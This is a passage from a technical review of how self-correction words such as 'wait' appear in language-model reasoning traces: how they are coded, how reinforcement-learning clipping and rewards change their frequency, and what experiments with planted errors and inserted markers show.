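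Models also revise without a marker. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors in AI agents, counts an error as recovered even if the agent never acknowledges it, because agents sometimes resolve a problem by continuing to work. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a less visible change, which it calls silent error correction. In its example, the written reasoning disagreed for three steps with an estimate of the answer the model was committed to, and then the two agreed again with no correction in the text. Someone reading only the text could find the agent's unannounced fix but could not detect this change.

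Some researchers nevertheless measure self-correction by counting markers. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), which tests how well models follow paths in images, defines self-correction frequency as the average number of markers in a reasoning trace. It uses a different word list for each model, and for three commercial models it counts markers in a summary because the full reasoning is not available. Differences between models could therefore reflect the word lists or the summaries as much as the reasoning.

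### Hedges, contrast words and "oh"

Many word lists mix repair markers with expressions that have other functions. For example, the list of thinking tokens that Ding and colleagues trained a model to avoid includes "wait", "maybe" and "however".

A hedge such as "maybe" weakens a claim without replacing it, as when a model writes that a garden's perimeter is "perhaps 22 metres". Hedges may still help a reader find mistakes. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *ReasoningFlow* that 78% of the steps reasoning models commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66% of those they expressed uncertainty about and 46% of those they judged negatively. Because most of the uncertain steps were correct, treating every expression of doubt as a correction would be a mistake.

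"However" and "but" can contrast two claims without retracting either. In "The perimeter is 22 metres. However, the gate takes up one metre", the first figure is still correct. The instructions for the automated judge in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) exclude simple contrast words unless they indicate an actual correction. A model can also use "alternatively" to introduce a second method without rejecting the first, yet *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) includes the word among its keywords for backtracking.

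"Oh" typically shows that the speaker has just learned or realised something. The sociologist John Heritage called it a "change-of-state token" in 1984. In one of the conversations that Schegloff and colleagues transcribed, a woman explains that she was asking about closed roads, not shelters, and the other speaker answers "Oh", which doesn't repair anything. In a chain of thought, "Oh, the garden has a gate" could lead to a revision, but the revision would be in the text after it.

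Even a list restricted to true repair markers needs checking against each model. During OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, the share of "wait"s written as "Wait" with a comma after it fell from 89% to 38%, as forms like "Wait no" became more common. A search for only the comma form would have missed most of the later "wait"s. Kou and colleagues also found a model that often opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" and rarely writes "wait".

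### A coding scheme

Four questions are enough to keep these things apart:

1. Is there a repair marker?
2. Can the coder point to the earlier step at issue?
3. Does the text change or replace that step?
4. If so, is the new version correct?

The invented passages below are about the cost of fencing a garden that measures 7 metres by 4. The correct fence length is 22 metres.

| Passage | Marker | Earlier step identified | Step changed | Change correct |
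|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The fence is 7 × 4 = 28 metres long. Wait, that's the area. The perimeter is 2 × (7 + 4) = 22 metres." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The perimeter is 2 × (7 + 4) = 22 metres. Wait, let me check. 7 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 22. Yes." | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| "The fence is 7 × 4 = 28 metres long. At £3 a metre, the perimeter of 2 × (7 + 4) = 22 metres costs £66." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
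| "The perimeter is 2 × (7 + 4) = 22 metres. Actually, the fence encloses the whole garden, so it is 7 × 4 = 28 metres long." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Counting markers would flag three of these passages, but only one of the three contains a successful self-correction. It would also miss the other successful self-correction, in which the model replaces 28 with 22 without using a marker. The passage with "Actually" is a revision, but it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

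The second question matters when a marker has no target. "Wait, this is a tricky problem" has a marker but doesn't address any earlier step, so the coder can stop there. The question is also the hardest to answer in long texts. In 71% of Levelt's error repairs, the speaker stopped during the faulty word or right after it, which makes the reparandum easy to find, but a model may replace a result it wrote thousands of tokens earlier.

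The coder should also record whether the original step was right. Otherwise, the scheme cannot distinguish a harmless check from a failed one, in which the model re-examines a wrong step and confirms it. Nor can it distinguish repairing an error from switching between two correct wordings. To calculate a success rate like Levelt's 46%, the researcher would need a list of all the errors in the text, including those the model never revisited.

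Existing schemes capture only part of self-repair in reasoning text. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step as a "correctness repair action" only if it is meant to check an earlier result and actually starts the check, for instance by recalculating. It then labels the action successful or unsuccessful, whether or not the text contains a marker. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares the candidate answer before and after each reflection, and finds that more than 90% of reflections confirm the existing answer. This method measures change and correctness directly, but it would miss a mistake that the model fixes before giving its first candidate answer, because it compares only answers.

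### How well coders agree

No published study appears to have applied the categories of Schegloff and colleagues or of Levelt to a chain of thought. *ReasoningFlow* comes closest, although it builds on research into the structure of written texts and arguments. It divides a chain of thought into steps, gives each step one of eight labels, such as planning, reasoning or reflection, and connects the steps with 14 kinds of link. Several of the links correspond to parts of a repair:

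| Link in *ReasoningFlow* | What it connects | Counterpart in the coding scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | A step and the plan to check it | Earlier step identified |
| Uncertain, negative | A step and a comment that doubts or rejects it | A hedge or a marker, with no change yet |
| Support | A step and a later, independent derivation of the same claim | Step not changed |
| Attack | A step and a later one that contradicts or corrects it | Step changed |
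| Backtrack | A plan and the alternative that replaces it | Plan changed |

None of the links requires a particular word, so the silent correction in the fencing example would count as an attack. The attack label also covers proofs by contradiction, which are not revisions because the model assumes something false on purpose and then refutes it.

Four of the researchers annotated 31 chains of thought from the model QwQ-32B-Preview, with two people working independently on each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.89 for the steps and 0.92 for the links. These values are high, but they don't measure agreement on where a step begins, because all the annotators used one colleague's division of the text into steps. The values also cover all labels together, so agreement on rare links such as "attack" could be lower.

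Language models then labelled 1,260 more chains of thought. Measured against the human annotations, their labels scored 0.87 out of 1 for steps but only 0.65 for links, which identify corrections. With that caveat, the results show why a coder should judge both versions of a revised step. When a model explicitly corrected a step soon after writing it, an automated judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements correct. Where the judge rated the original correct, the revision may resemble Levelt's appropriateness repairs, or the labelling model or the judge may have made a mistake.

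Other projects report lower agreement. Levelt's two coders assigned the same category to 73% of 514 repairs before they discussed their differences, a figure not adjusted for chance. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, three annotators sorted 100 mismatches between a model's text and its apparent answer into five types, including silent error correction. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.71. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* reports that its language-model judges and keyword matching gave the same label to more than 85% of steps. That figure may overstate their agreement because one of the three labels is "others". If each method randomly gave that label to 90% of steps, the two would still agree on more than 80% of steps.

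Automated judges can also get the direction of a trend wrong. Kou and colleagues had a panel of experts decide which of 60 sentences from OLMo-3 were real revisions. With the sample weighted to represent all the text, the experts' labels put the share of revisions at 1.3% before reinforcement learning and 15.9% after it. One language-model judge's labels gave 26.0% before and 12.9% after, a fall instead of a rise. A second judge came close to the experts, with 1.5% and 12.9%. The first judge had agreed with the experts reasonably well sentence by sentence (chance-corrected agreement of 0.64), but its errors were concentrated in the text from before reinforcement learning. The experts chose their labels by discussion, without coding independently first, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed. A comparison of two clipping rules could be reversed in the same way if a judge misread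 one model's style more often than the other's.

### Where the comparison with speech breaks down

Levelt and Cutler (1983) explain in *Prosodic marking in speech repair* that a speaker repairing an utterance has to show the listener that something was wrong, where it was and how to fix it, and can use tone of voice to do so. A chain of thought has no listener waiting for clarification. The model can use an earlier step or ignore it without indicating which, so there is less reason to mark a change.

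Speakers are also under time pressure. One explanation of "uh" is that it keeps others from interrupting while the speaker searches for a word. Nobody can interrupt a model in this way, so a "Hmm" in its text doesn't serve that purpose. Limits on response length put some pressure on a model to be brief, but it isn't penalised for pausing.

Speakers and models also make different kinds of errors. Most error repairs in Levelt's corpus replaced a wrong word, often the name of a colour that the speaker could see and presumably knew. The nearest equivalent in a model may be when the sampling software happens to pick an improbable wrong digit. Many errors in reasoning text are instead false inferences or poor plans. Levelt's speakers rarely dropped one message for another (10 cases in 959), but they were describing patterns in front of them. A model working on a hard problem has to search for a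 solution, so it will probably abandon more attempts.

Levelt argues that speakers have little access to the process that produces their speech and detect errors mainly by listening to what they say, aloud or in inner speech. A model also takes its own text as input, since each new token depends on the tokens before it. But speakers compare what they hear with what they meant to say, and it is unclear whether a model has anything like that intention.

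People learn to repair their speech in conversation, whereas a model learns repair markers such as "wait" from written examples and from reward. Most published writing contains few visible repairs because writers delete their mistakes. Kou and colleagues traced "wait" mainly to training data that contain worked reasoning. In 17 of 18 cases, a model that rarely used the word before reinforcement learning still rarely used it afterwards, even though accuracy usually rose substantially. When developers trained such models on examples of reasoning, 13 of 14 started using it. A model can therefore learn "wait" as part of the style of those examples, and GRPO's shared advantage can reinforce the word even where it has no effect on the reasoning.

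## How often models revise, hedge and backtrack as training proceeds

No published study appears to have varied only the clipping rule and counted revisions, hedges or backtracking. Some studies vary the rule but measure entropy, response length or accuracy. Others track behaviour across checkpoints under a single clipping rule. Together, they provide much more evidence about how reinforcement learning affects these behaviours than about the effect of clipping.

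### Runs that change the clip

Liu, Dong and colleagues came close to measuring how clipping affects revision during training when they tested DLER, their method for training a model to give shorter answers. Two of their runs on DeepSeek-R1-7B differ only in the upper clipping bound. Entropy collapsed with the usual bound, but dipped and then rose with a higher one. Response length levelled off in both runs, and with the higher bound it settled at about 2,000 tokens, well under the 4,000-token limit. They counted reflective words only in the finished model, for which they had also changed how they selected questions.

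Raising the upper clipping bound helps improbable tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares versions of DAPO with different upper bounds, at the positions where the trained model's predictions differ most from the base model's. With the higher bound, substantially more of the trained model's top-ranked tokens were ones to which the base model had given very low probability. Such cases remained rare, and the comparison does not separate reflective words from others. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) removes clipping in runs with random rewards, which favour no particular kind of response. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and could rise without it.

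Entropy, however, is a poor substitute for a count of revisions. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the least probable 1% of tokens with the highest-entropy 1% at the first step of training Qwen3-14B-Base. "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" were common among the improbable tokens, while the high-entropy tokens were mostly line breaks and ordinary terms such as "sqrt" and "times". When the researchers rewarded entropy directly, out-of-place words like "cost" and "fine" appeared more often and training collapsed sooner.

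Huang and colleagues also tracked how often "but", "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "however" appeared during training. These words stayed more frequent under their own method, Lp-Reg, than under GRPO. Lp-Reg removes the lower clipping bound and sets the upper one at 10, but it also adds a penalty that keeps improbable words in low-scoring responses from disappearing. Removing the lower bound would by itself let training reduce the probability of such words faster, so the penalty more likely explains why they remained. Lp-Reg also outperformed GRPO when each batch was used for only one update, a setting in which neither method's clipping has any effect.

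*When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) compares matched runs that differ only in whether the objective is clipped. The clipped runs produce substantially more responses that end in a repeating loop. But the runs use self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, and the clip does not act on the probability ratio. Looping is also different from revising, although a loop containing "wait" could greatly inflate counts of that word.

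### More checking, less backtracking

Studies that use a single clipping rule throughout show how much training can change how often models revise, hedge and backtrack. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model as it trained on logic puzzles, first by imitating a DeepSeek model's correct solutions and then by reinforcement learning with GSPO. They tested the model on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, although neither training stage included mathematics. A classifier divided each response into passages and labelled each passage by its function.

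| Passages per response | Before training | After imitation | After GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | – | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Checking | 0.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Setting up notation | – | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Hypothesising | About 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Backtracking | About 0 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The model began hypothesising and backtracking during imitation, then mostly stopped doing both during GSPO, while checking kept increasing. The longest unbroken run of computing, checking and setting up grew from an average of 3.2 passages to 6.6. On the training puzzles, hypothesising and backtracking fell by 95–98% within 20 steps as the model solved more of them.

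The classifier's agreement with the consensus of language-model judges averaged 0.80 out of 1 across nine labels, so the small backtracking figures are approximate. It also relies on software that splits the text partly at words like "Wait", so it could miss a change of plan that has no such marker. Neither weakness seems large enough to produce a fivefold fall. Token-level clipping can't explain the fall either, because GSPO masks whole responses. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once the model could usually recognise a productive approach, pursuing it further earned more reward than looking for alternatives.

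*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that checking rose during a GRPO run. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards only for a correct answer and the right format. They used a program to find the sentence where the correct answer first appeared in each response, then counted checking words before and after it. Both counts rose during training. The earlier checks may have helped the model reach the answer, but the later ones came after it had done so.

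Among responses to the same question, the correct ones repeated their final answer more often than the wrong ones, so GRPO would reinforce this repetition. The repetition doesn't have to help for this to happen, because a response that reaches its answer early has more room to repeat it. Wei and colleagues leave clipping out of their derivation, so their explanation would apply under any of the clipping rules.

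In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained very small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, to multiply numbers, mark each step as right or wrong, and retry the steps they marked wrong. After GRPO, the models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones, and their judgement did not improve overall.

In a separate test where checking was optional, GRPO made a 4-million-parameter model check much more often when the sampling temperature during training was 1.25, but checking stayed infrequent at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how evenly the software draws among the possible next tokens, so a higher value produces more varied attempts. Yu and colleagues argue that checking helps only if a retry has some chance of doing better. These models use no natural language, so the result may not apply to words like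 "wait" and "actually". As in the OLMo result, though, a model can check more often while becoming less likely to change its approach.

This distinction may explain why reports on larger models seem to conflict. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million responses from hundreds of checkpoints in three domains, and found that mid-response changes of strategy are rare and do not become more frequent with training. Kou and colleagues' experts, by contrast, found that revisions became much more common in OLMo-3's text during reinforcement learning. A revision can be as small as a corrected sum, so revisions could become more common while changes of strategy stayed rare.

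The timing of the measurement also matters. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) divides training into a short stage of rapid gains and a long plateau. Words important to reasoning became more frequent in the first stage. On the plateau, more than 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update. A token in that 99% could still become several times more likely, as "Wait" would if its probability rose from 0.02 to 0.07.

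### Reward and the direction of change

DLER used a higher clipping bound, but its responses became much shorter during training because any response over 4,000 tokens scored zero. This suggests that a higher bound is not enough to make a model reflect more. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the average length fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 10,499 to 2,466 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy did not fall on any of the benchmarks.

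On AIME 2024, the larger model's average count of reflective words fell from 207 per response to 51. Its responses shortened from 13,241 tokens to 3,230, so the rate stayed at about 16 reflective words per 1,000 tokens, and on average the model used fewer of them only because it wrote less.

Right and wrong answers differ in a way the average doesn't show. Liu, Dong and colleagues split responses into steps at blank lines and counted words from a list that includes "Wait", "But" and "Backtrack".

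| Reflective words | Before training | After DLER |
|---|---|---|
| Per correct response | 85 | 28 |
| Per incorrect response | 361 | 81 |
| Per step, correct responses | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Per step, incorrect responses | 0.49 | 0.62 |

After training, reflective words became less common in the steps of correct responses and more common in those of incorrect ones. The model may have learned to reflect mainly when it was struggling. The questions it failed after training may also have differed from those it failed before.

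DLER's runs suggest that the choice of questions affected response length more visibly than the clipping bound did. Raising the bound restored entropy, but responses stayed short. They grew again, towards the 4,000-token limit, only when the team also dropped questions on which the model's attempts had all succeeded or all failed. Many of the questions with only successes were easy enough for the model to answer very briefly.

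Other teams have changed the reward or the advantage without changing the algorithm. Maniparambil and colleagues gave a bonus to correct responses that the model would have been unlikely to produce before GSPO training. With this bonus, hypothesising and backtracking stayed much closer to their earlier levels, and the model solved more of the hard problems. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) did the opposite by capping the advantage of ten words, including "wait" and "perhaps", at −0.5 even in correct responses. GRPO then produced shorter responses.

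The reward can therefore change the frequency of these behaviours severalfold or reverse their trend. The clip could still matter, because a length limit that cut reflective words by three quarters would hide the effect of a clip that slowed the spread of "Wait" by a third. DLER rules out only the claim that a looser clip produces more reflection whatever the reward.

A rule that keeps every update can even teach a model to reflect less. Wei and colleagues shortened some training responses by cutting the reasoning soon after the correct answer and adding a closing statement, then scored the shortened versions higher than the originals. The model rarely stopped at such points, so the tokens that ended the reasoning were improbable, and GRPO's upper bound would soon have masked their updates. The team replaced the clip on these tokens with GClip, which keeps the update but limits its weight.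 CISPO does the same, though MiniMax used it to preserve words that prolong reasoning. The models Wei and colleagues trained reasoned more briefly, and most of the reduction came after the answer had appeared.

Reflective words can become more frequent even when training doesn't directly raise their probability. In *OPD-Aha* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model that answers questions about images learns from a teacher with a closer view of them. Just before the points where the model wrote words like "wait", the training target lowered the total probability of such words, but it lowered the probability of the mistaken continuation even more, so the words became more frequent. A masked "Wait" under GRPO can become more likely in the same way.

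### Whether hedges move with repair markers

Many counts combine backtracking words such as "wait" with hedges such as "perhaps", so they cannot show whether a model has stopped using one kind but not the other. Kim and colleagues counted ten words, including "wait" and "actually" along with "maybe", "might" and "likely". They applied GRPO with an upper clipping bound of 1.28 from three starting points. The combined count rose slightly in DeepSeek-R1-7B, fell in Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, and rose quickly in the same model with it off.

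The team also had GPT-5.4 count expressions of uncertainty. The average rose from 21.4 per response before GRPO to 24.4 after it, and the count varied more between responses. Both averages are far below the roughly 180 listed words per response that DeepSeek-R1-7B wrote on a set of hard questions. Either many of the listed words express no uncertainty or GPT-5.4 misses many expressions in long texts. Its instructions gave "wait" and "hmm" as examples of hedging, so its count does not separate hedges from repair markers either.

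*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses separate phrase lists for self-correction, hedging and admissions of ignorance. Training DeepSeek-R1-7B with GRPO markedly reduced self-correction phrases per token on AIME 2025. The paper's own method, RLCM, adds a reward based on a small network that takes the model's internal state as input and estimates whether the reasoning so far will lead to the right answer. The RLCM-trained model produced fewer hedges and admissions of ignorance than either the starting model or the GRPO-trained one, but its rate of self-correction phrases stayed about the same.

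The lists are imperfect. The hedging list includes "approximately" and "around", which in mathematics often just introduce a rounded number, and the self-correction list includes "let me think". Some sentences match both lists, such as "Wait, maybe *f(n)* is related to the Möbius function", from *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026). This overlap would make the two categories seem to move together, so it is unlikely to explain their separation under RLCM.

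Self-distillation gives mixed results. When Kim and colleagues trained a model to match a copy of itself that had seen the solution, the judge's count of uncertainty expressions fell to 9.2. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) reports that a related method called OPSD made the same ten words more frequent as training went on, while the paper's proposed alternative kept them stable. The two methods differed most on "wait", which appeared 7.42 times per 1,000 tokens under OPSD and 3.58 times under the alternative. "Maybe", "perhaps" and "alternatively" were also more common under OPSD, so hedges and repair markers moved in the same direction here.

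A steady count can also hide a change in how a model uses a word. Huang and colleagues found that under GRPO, "wait" and "perhaps" came to appear mostly where the model gave them a high probability and had little uncertainty about the next token. Such a "perhaps" still counts as a hedge, but it may no longer mark real uncertainty.

### What the model learned beforehand

In 2025, Huang and colleagues wrote that words like "wait" and "perhaps" are abundant in pretrained models, and argued that reinforcement learning gradually eliminates them by penalising them too heavily. Their abundance is compatible with the low probabilities MiniMax reported, because a word with a small chance of appearing at each of thousands of positions will still appear often.

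Later work, including Kou and colleagues' study of "wait", traced much of this behaviour to examples that models see before reinforcement learning. The OLMo 3 model that Maniparambil and colleagues used had already learned to follow instructions, but it hardly ever backtracked on hard mathematics until it was trained to imitate puzzle solutions.

How often a model uses reflective words at the start seems to influence whether training increases or decreases them. They increased in R1-Zero and Qwen3-4B-Base, both trained from base models, and in Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off, which used few of them at first. They decreased in Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, which initially used more of them than the other two starting points that Kim and colleagues tested. One explanation is that reinforcement learning adds reflection when a model has too little for the task and removes it when there is too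 much. DeepSeek-R1-7B does not fit this explanation well, because it began with many reflective words and gained a few more.

The variety of the training questions also affects how often a model expresses doubt. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off on 1, 64 or 512 questions, and under GRPO the model used the ten words more often as the number of questions grew. A model that practises on only a few problems may express less doubt because those problems become familiar. This could help explain why the OLMo model backtracked less on its puzzles, which were of only four types.

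### Three results from one starting model

Three teams began with DeepSeek-R1-7B and reached different results, so the starting model cannot explain the disagreement.

| | Kim and colleagues | Wang, Zuo and colleagues | Liu, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit in training (tokens) | 20,480 | About 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Upper clipping bound | 1.28 | As far from 1 as the lower bound | Raised |
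| Words counted | Hedges and repair markers | Self-correction phrases | Repair markers and contrast words |
| Change per response | Slight rise | – | 207 to 51 |
| Change per token | – | Marked fall | Almost none |

Self-correction words became less frequent per token in only one run, the one whose objective sets clipping bounds equally far above and below 1. This fits MiniMax's account, but the evidence is weak because the runs differed in their word lists and training questions. Also, if the team used each batch only once, the upper bound would have blocked few updates even without being raised.

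The length limits are another possible cause. Before training, the model averaged more than 13,000 tokens on AIME 2024. With a limit of 8,000, many attempts at questions that hard would be cut off before giving an answer and scored as wrong, even without an explicit length penalty. Training would then reduce whatever is common in long responses. But a limit alone doesn't explain the per-token results, since the strictest limit left the density of reflective words almost unchanged.

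Wang, Zuo and colleagues also sampled their training responses at a temperature of 0.8, while Kim and colleagues used 1.0. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.02 and "The" has 0.60 at a temperature of 1, the model writes "The" 30 times for each "Wait". At 0.8 the ratio is about 70 to 1, so the training responses contain fewer examples of "Wait". All three teams tested their models at 0.6, where the ratio is nearly 290 to 1. At that temperature, a rare word can become several times more probable and still hardly appear in the counts.

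The average number of reflective words per response also depends on the model's accuracy. Before DLER training, incorrect responses contained about four times as many reflective words as correct ones. If accuracy had risen from 50% to 60% while the number of reflective words in each kind of response stayed the same, the average would have fallen from 223 to 195. A clipping rule that only made the model better at arithmetic could therefore seem to reduce reflection by about 12%.

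## Experiments that insert, delete or corrupt revisions

Counts of "Wait" can't show whether the word helps a model correct its errors, so researchers test this by editing the text. They stop a model mid-response, change what it has written and let it continue. They have used three designs, which the pens example can illustrate:

- Add a marker. The researcher inserts "Wait" after "12 × £2 = £24" and checks whether the model reaches £8 more often. This measures the word's effect at that point, which may differ from its effect where the model would have written it unprompted.
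- Block a marker. The researcher prevents the model from writing "Wait". If accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need the word, but it may still have needed the correction and made it in other words.
- Plant an error. The researcher changes a correct "£8" to "£9" and checks whether the model recovers. This is the most direct test of self-correction because the location of the error is known. But a planted error may be easier to notice than one the model found plausible enough to write.

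### Recovery from planted errors

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the work of seven models. Only two of these, QwQ and R1, were advertised as reasoning models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered a detail, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing × with ÷, and the original model finished the solution.

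| Percentage of answers correct | School problems (GSM8K), no error | With planted error | Competition problems (MATH-500), no error | With planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
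| R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

All seven models sometimes recovered, and the two large ordinary models did so on more than 40% of the school problems. In one case, Llama calculated overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate, then wrote "However, the problem states she receives 1.2 times" and redid the calculation. Other corrections had no such marker. Silver and colleagues conclude that training for long reasoning amplifies an ability that models already have.

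QwQ's ability to correct itself depended on the style of the text. When a different model had written the opening, QwQ's score on school problems with a planted error fell from 66.4% to 24.0%, while R1's hardly changed. If self-correction depends on writing style, a clipping rule that changes the style could also weaken self-correction.

Most of the errors in this study were slips that a model could catch by rereading the question, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this may make recovery too easy. They also graded only the final answer, so they would have counted a model that ignored the altered line as having recovered.

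### The same error from a user

A model that leaves an error in place may not know better, or it may know but fail to check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response. The difference is a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

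A version of Llama 8B trained on R1's responses solved 59.9% of one set of problems when the error was its own and 69.2% when it was the user's. This relative drop of about 13% is called the blind spot. The blind spot was 97% for the ordinary version of Llama 8B on the same problems and averaged 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models.

Tsui then added "Wait" after the error in the model's response, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also reduced it, but by less.

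| Percentage of answers correct after an error in the model's own response | No marker | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

The Qwen3 rows compare the ordinary and reasoning modes of the same model, so the parameters are identical. In ordinary mode, Qwen3-32B corrected almost none of the errors, but adding one word was enough for it to correct most of them. A model that rarely corrects itself may therefore still be able to do so.

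Part of the benefit may come from making the model continue at all. In Tsui's example of a failure, the model answers that 1 + 1 is 3 and ends its turn. Any added word would keep it from stopping there, but the choice of word seems to matter too, since "But" and "However" helped less.

Every "Wait" in this test also followed a planted error, so the blind spot doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in normal use. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these errors, and may not have known the right answer in the other cases.

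Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The median example in typical instruction datasets contains no correction markers, while the medians in two large reasoning datasets are 30 and 170. Training Llama 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, nearly all non-mathematical, reduced its blind spot on the test problems by 76%. This agrees with Kou and colleagues' finding that models learn to use "wait" mainly from worked reasoning examples.

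### Adding "Wait" to a model that already writes it

Reasoning models have much less to gain from an added "Wait". In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models on problems that all nine had solved. They cut off each response at one of five points, altered the text in one of seven ways and had the model finish it eight times. A problem counted as solved if at least five of the eight answers were correct. Most models scored close to perfect after most changes, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

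The team also used a classifier to find sentences that expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. These made up 15.3% of sentences in unaltered responses. The share rose sharply after a change, especially one that introduced noise or an error, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt often accompanies recovery but doesn't guarantee it, since it was only slightly more common in responses that ended correctly.

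In the table, the change in length is the median across the nine models. The gain from adding "Wait" on logic problems is an average over models and cut-off points.

| Change to the reasoning | Change in response length | Gain from adding "Wait" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6% | 0.2 |
| Wrong step | +16% | 0.8 |
| False mathematical fact | +20% | 0.7 |
| Random characters | +18% | 1.3 |
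| Unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +158% | 2.1 |
| Start of an unrelated chain of thought | +35% | 10.5 |
| Whole text so far reworded | −37% | 1.4 |

After a wrong step, "Wait" added less than one point, probably because these models already recovered in most cases and often expressed doubt unprompted. It helped most after the start of an unrelated chain of thought. That text resembles the models' own writing, so they may take longer to detect that it is unrelated.

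Recovering from a change can make a response much longer, but the added length doesn't correspond to how misleading the change is. A Wikipedia paragraph more than doubled the typical response length, while a wrong step added about a sixth. These figures are medians, and models differed widely. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote more than four times as much after every kind of change, even a correct step.

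When another model paraphrased the reasoning so far while preserving its content, by contrast, the share of doubtful sentences fell to 6.8%. It was still only 7.6% in the original model's continuation, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Von Recum and colleagues see this as evidence that doubt is an important recovery mechanism. But paraphrasing also changes much else about the style, and the paraphrase contained no planted error to recover from. The models may have started working more briskly in general, as QwQ seemed to do when it continued another model's text.

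Accuracy depended more on which model continued a response than on which model had started it. When QwQ-32B continued altered responses started by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it solved 97% of the problems. When the small model continued QwQ's responses, it solved 67%, about the same as when it continued its own.

A "Wait" that researchers add can also have a different effect from one the model writes unprompted. In models trained with GRPO, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found spontaneous changes of strategy in about 6.3% of responses, and these responses were usually less accurate than the rest. The changes may not have caused the lower accuracy, since a model may change strategy because its first approach is already failing. The researchers then queried the model again with its response and the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, this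 raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the model had been uncertain, whereas spontaneous changes did not reliably help under uncertainty. The cue also gave the model a second attempt at the problem, which could account for some of the gain.

### Blocking improbable "Wait"s

If clipping mainly affects low-probability uses of "Wait", it matters whether they are useful. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied passages in which a model rechecks earlier work only to confirm it. The first word of these passages tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections, so the team blocked models from writing "wait" or "Wait" wherever its probability was below a threshold.

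Each cell in the table gives the change in average length, followed by the change in accuracy in percentage points, across four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Blocked below 0.1 | Blocked below 0.3 | Blocked below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −6.3%, +1.2 | −6.5%, +0.3 | −18.7%, −0.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +1.8%, −0.1 | −4.7%, +1.5 | −17.2%, −1.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −1.3%, +0.4 | −0.6%, +0.7 | −12.2%, −1.0 |
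| QwQ-32B | −1.0%, +0.2 | −2.6%, 0.0 | −9.6%, −1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.4%, −0.2 | −2.7%, −0.2 | −8.4%, −0.6 |

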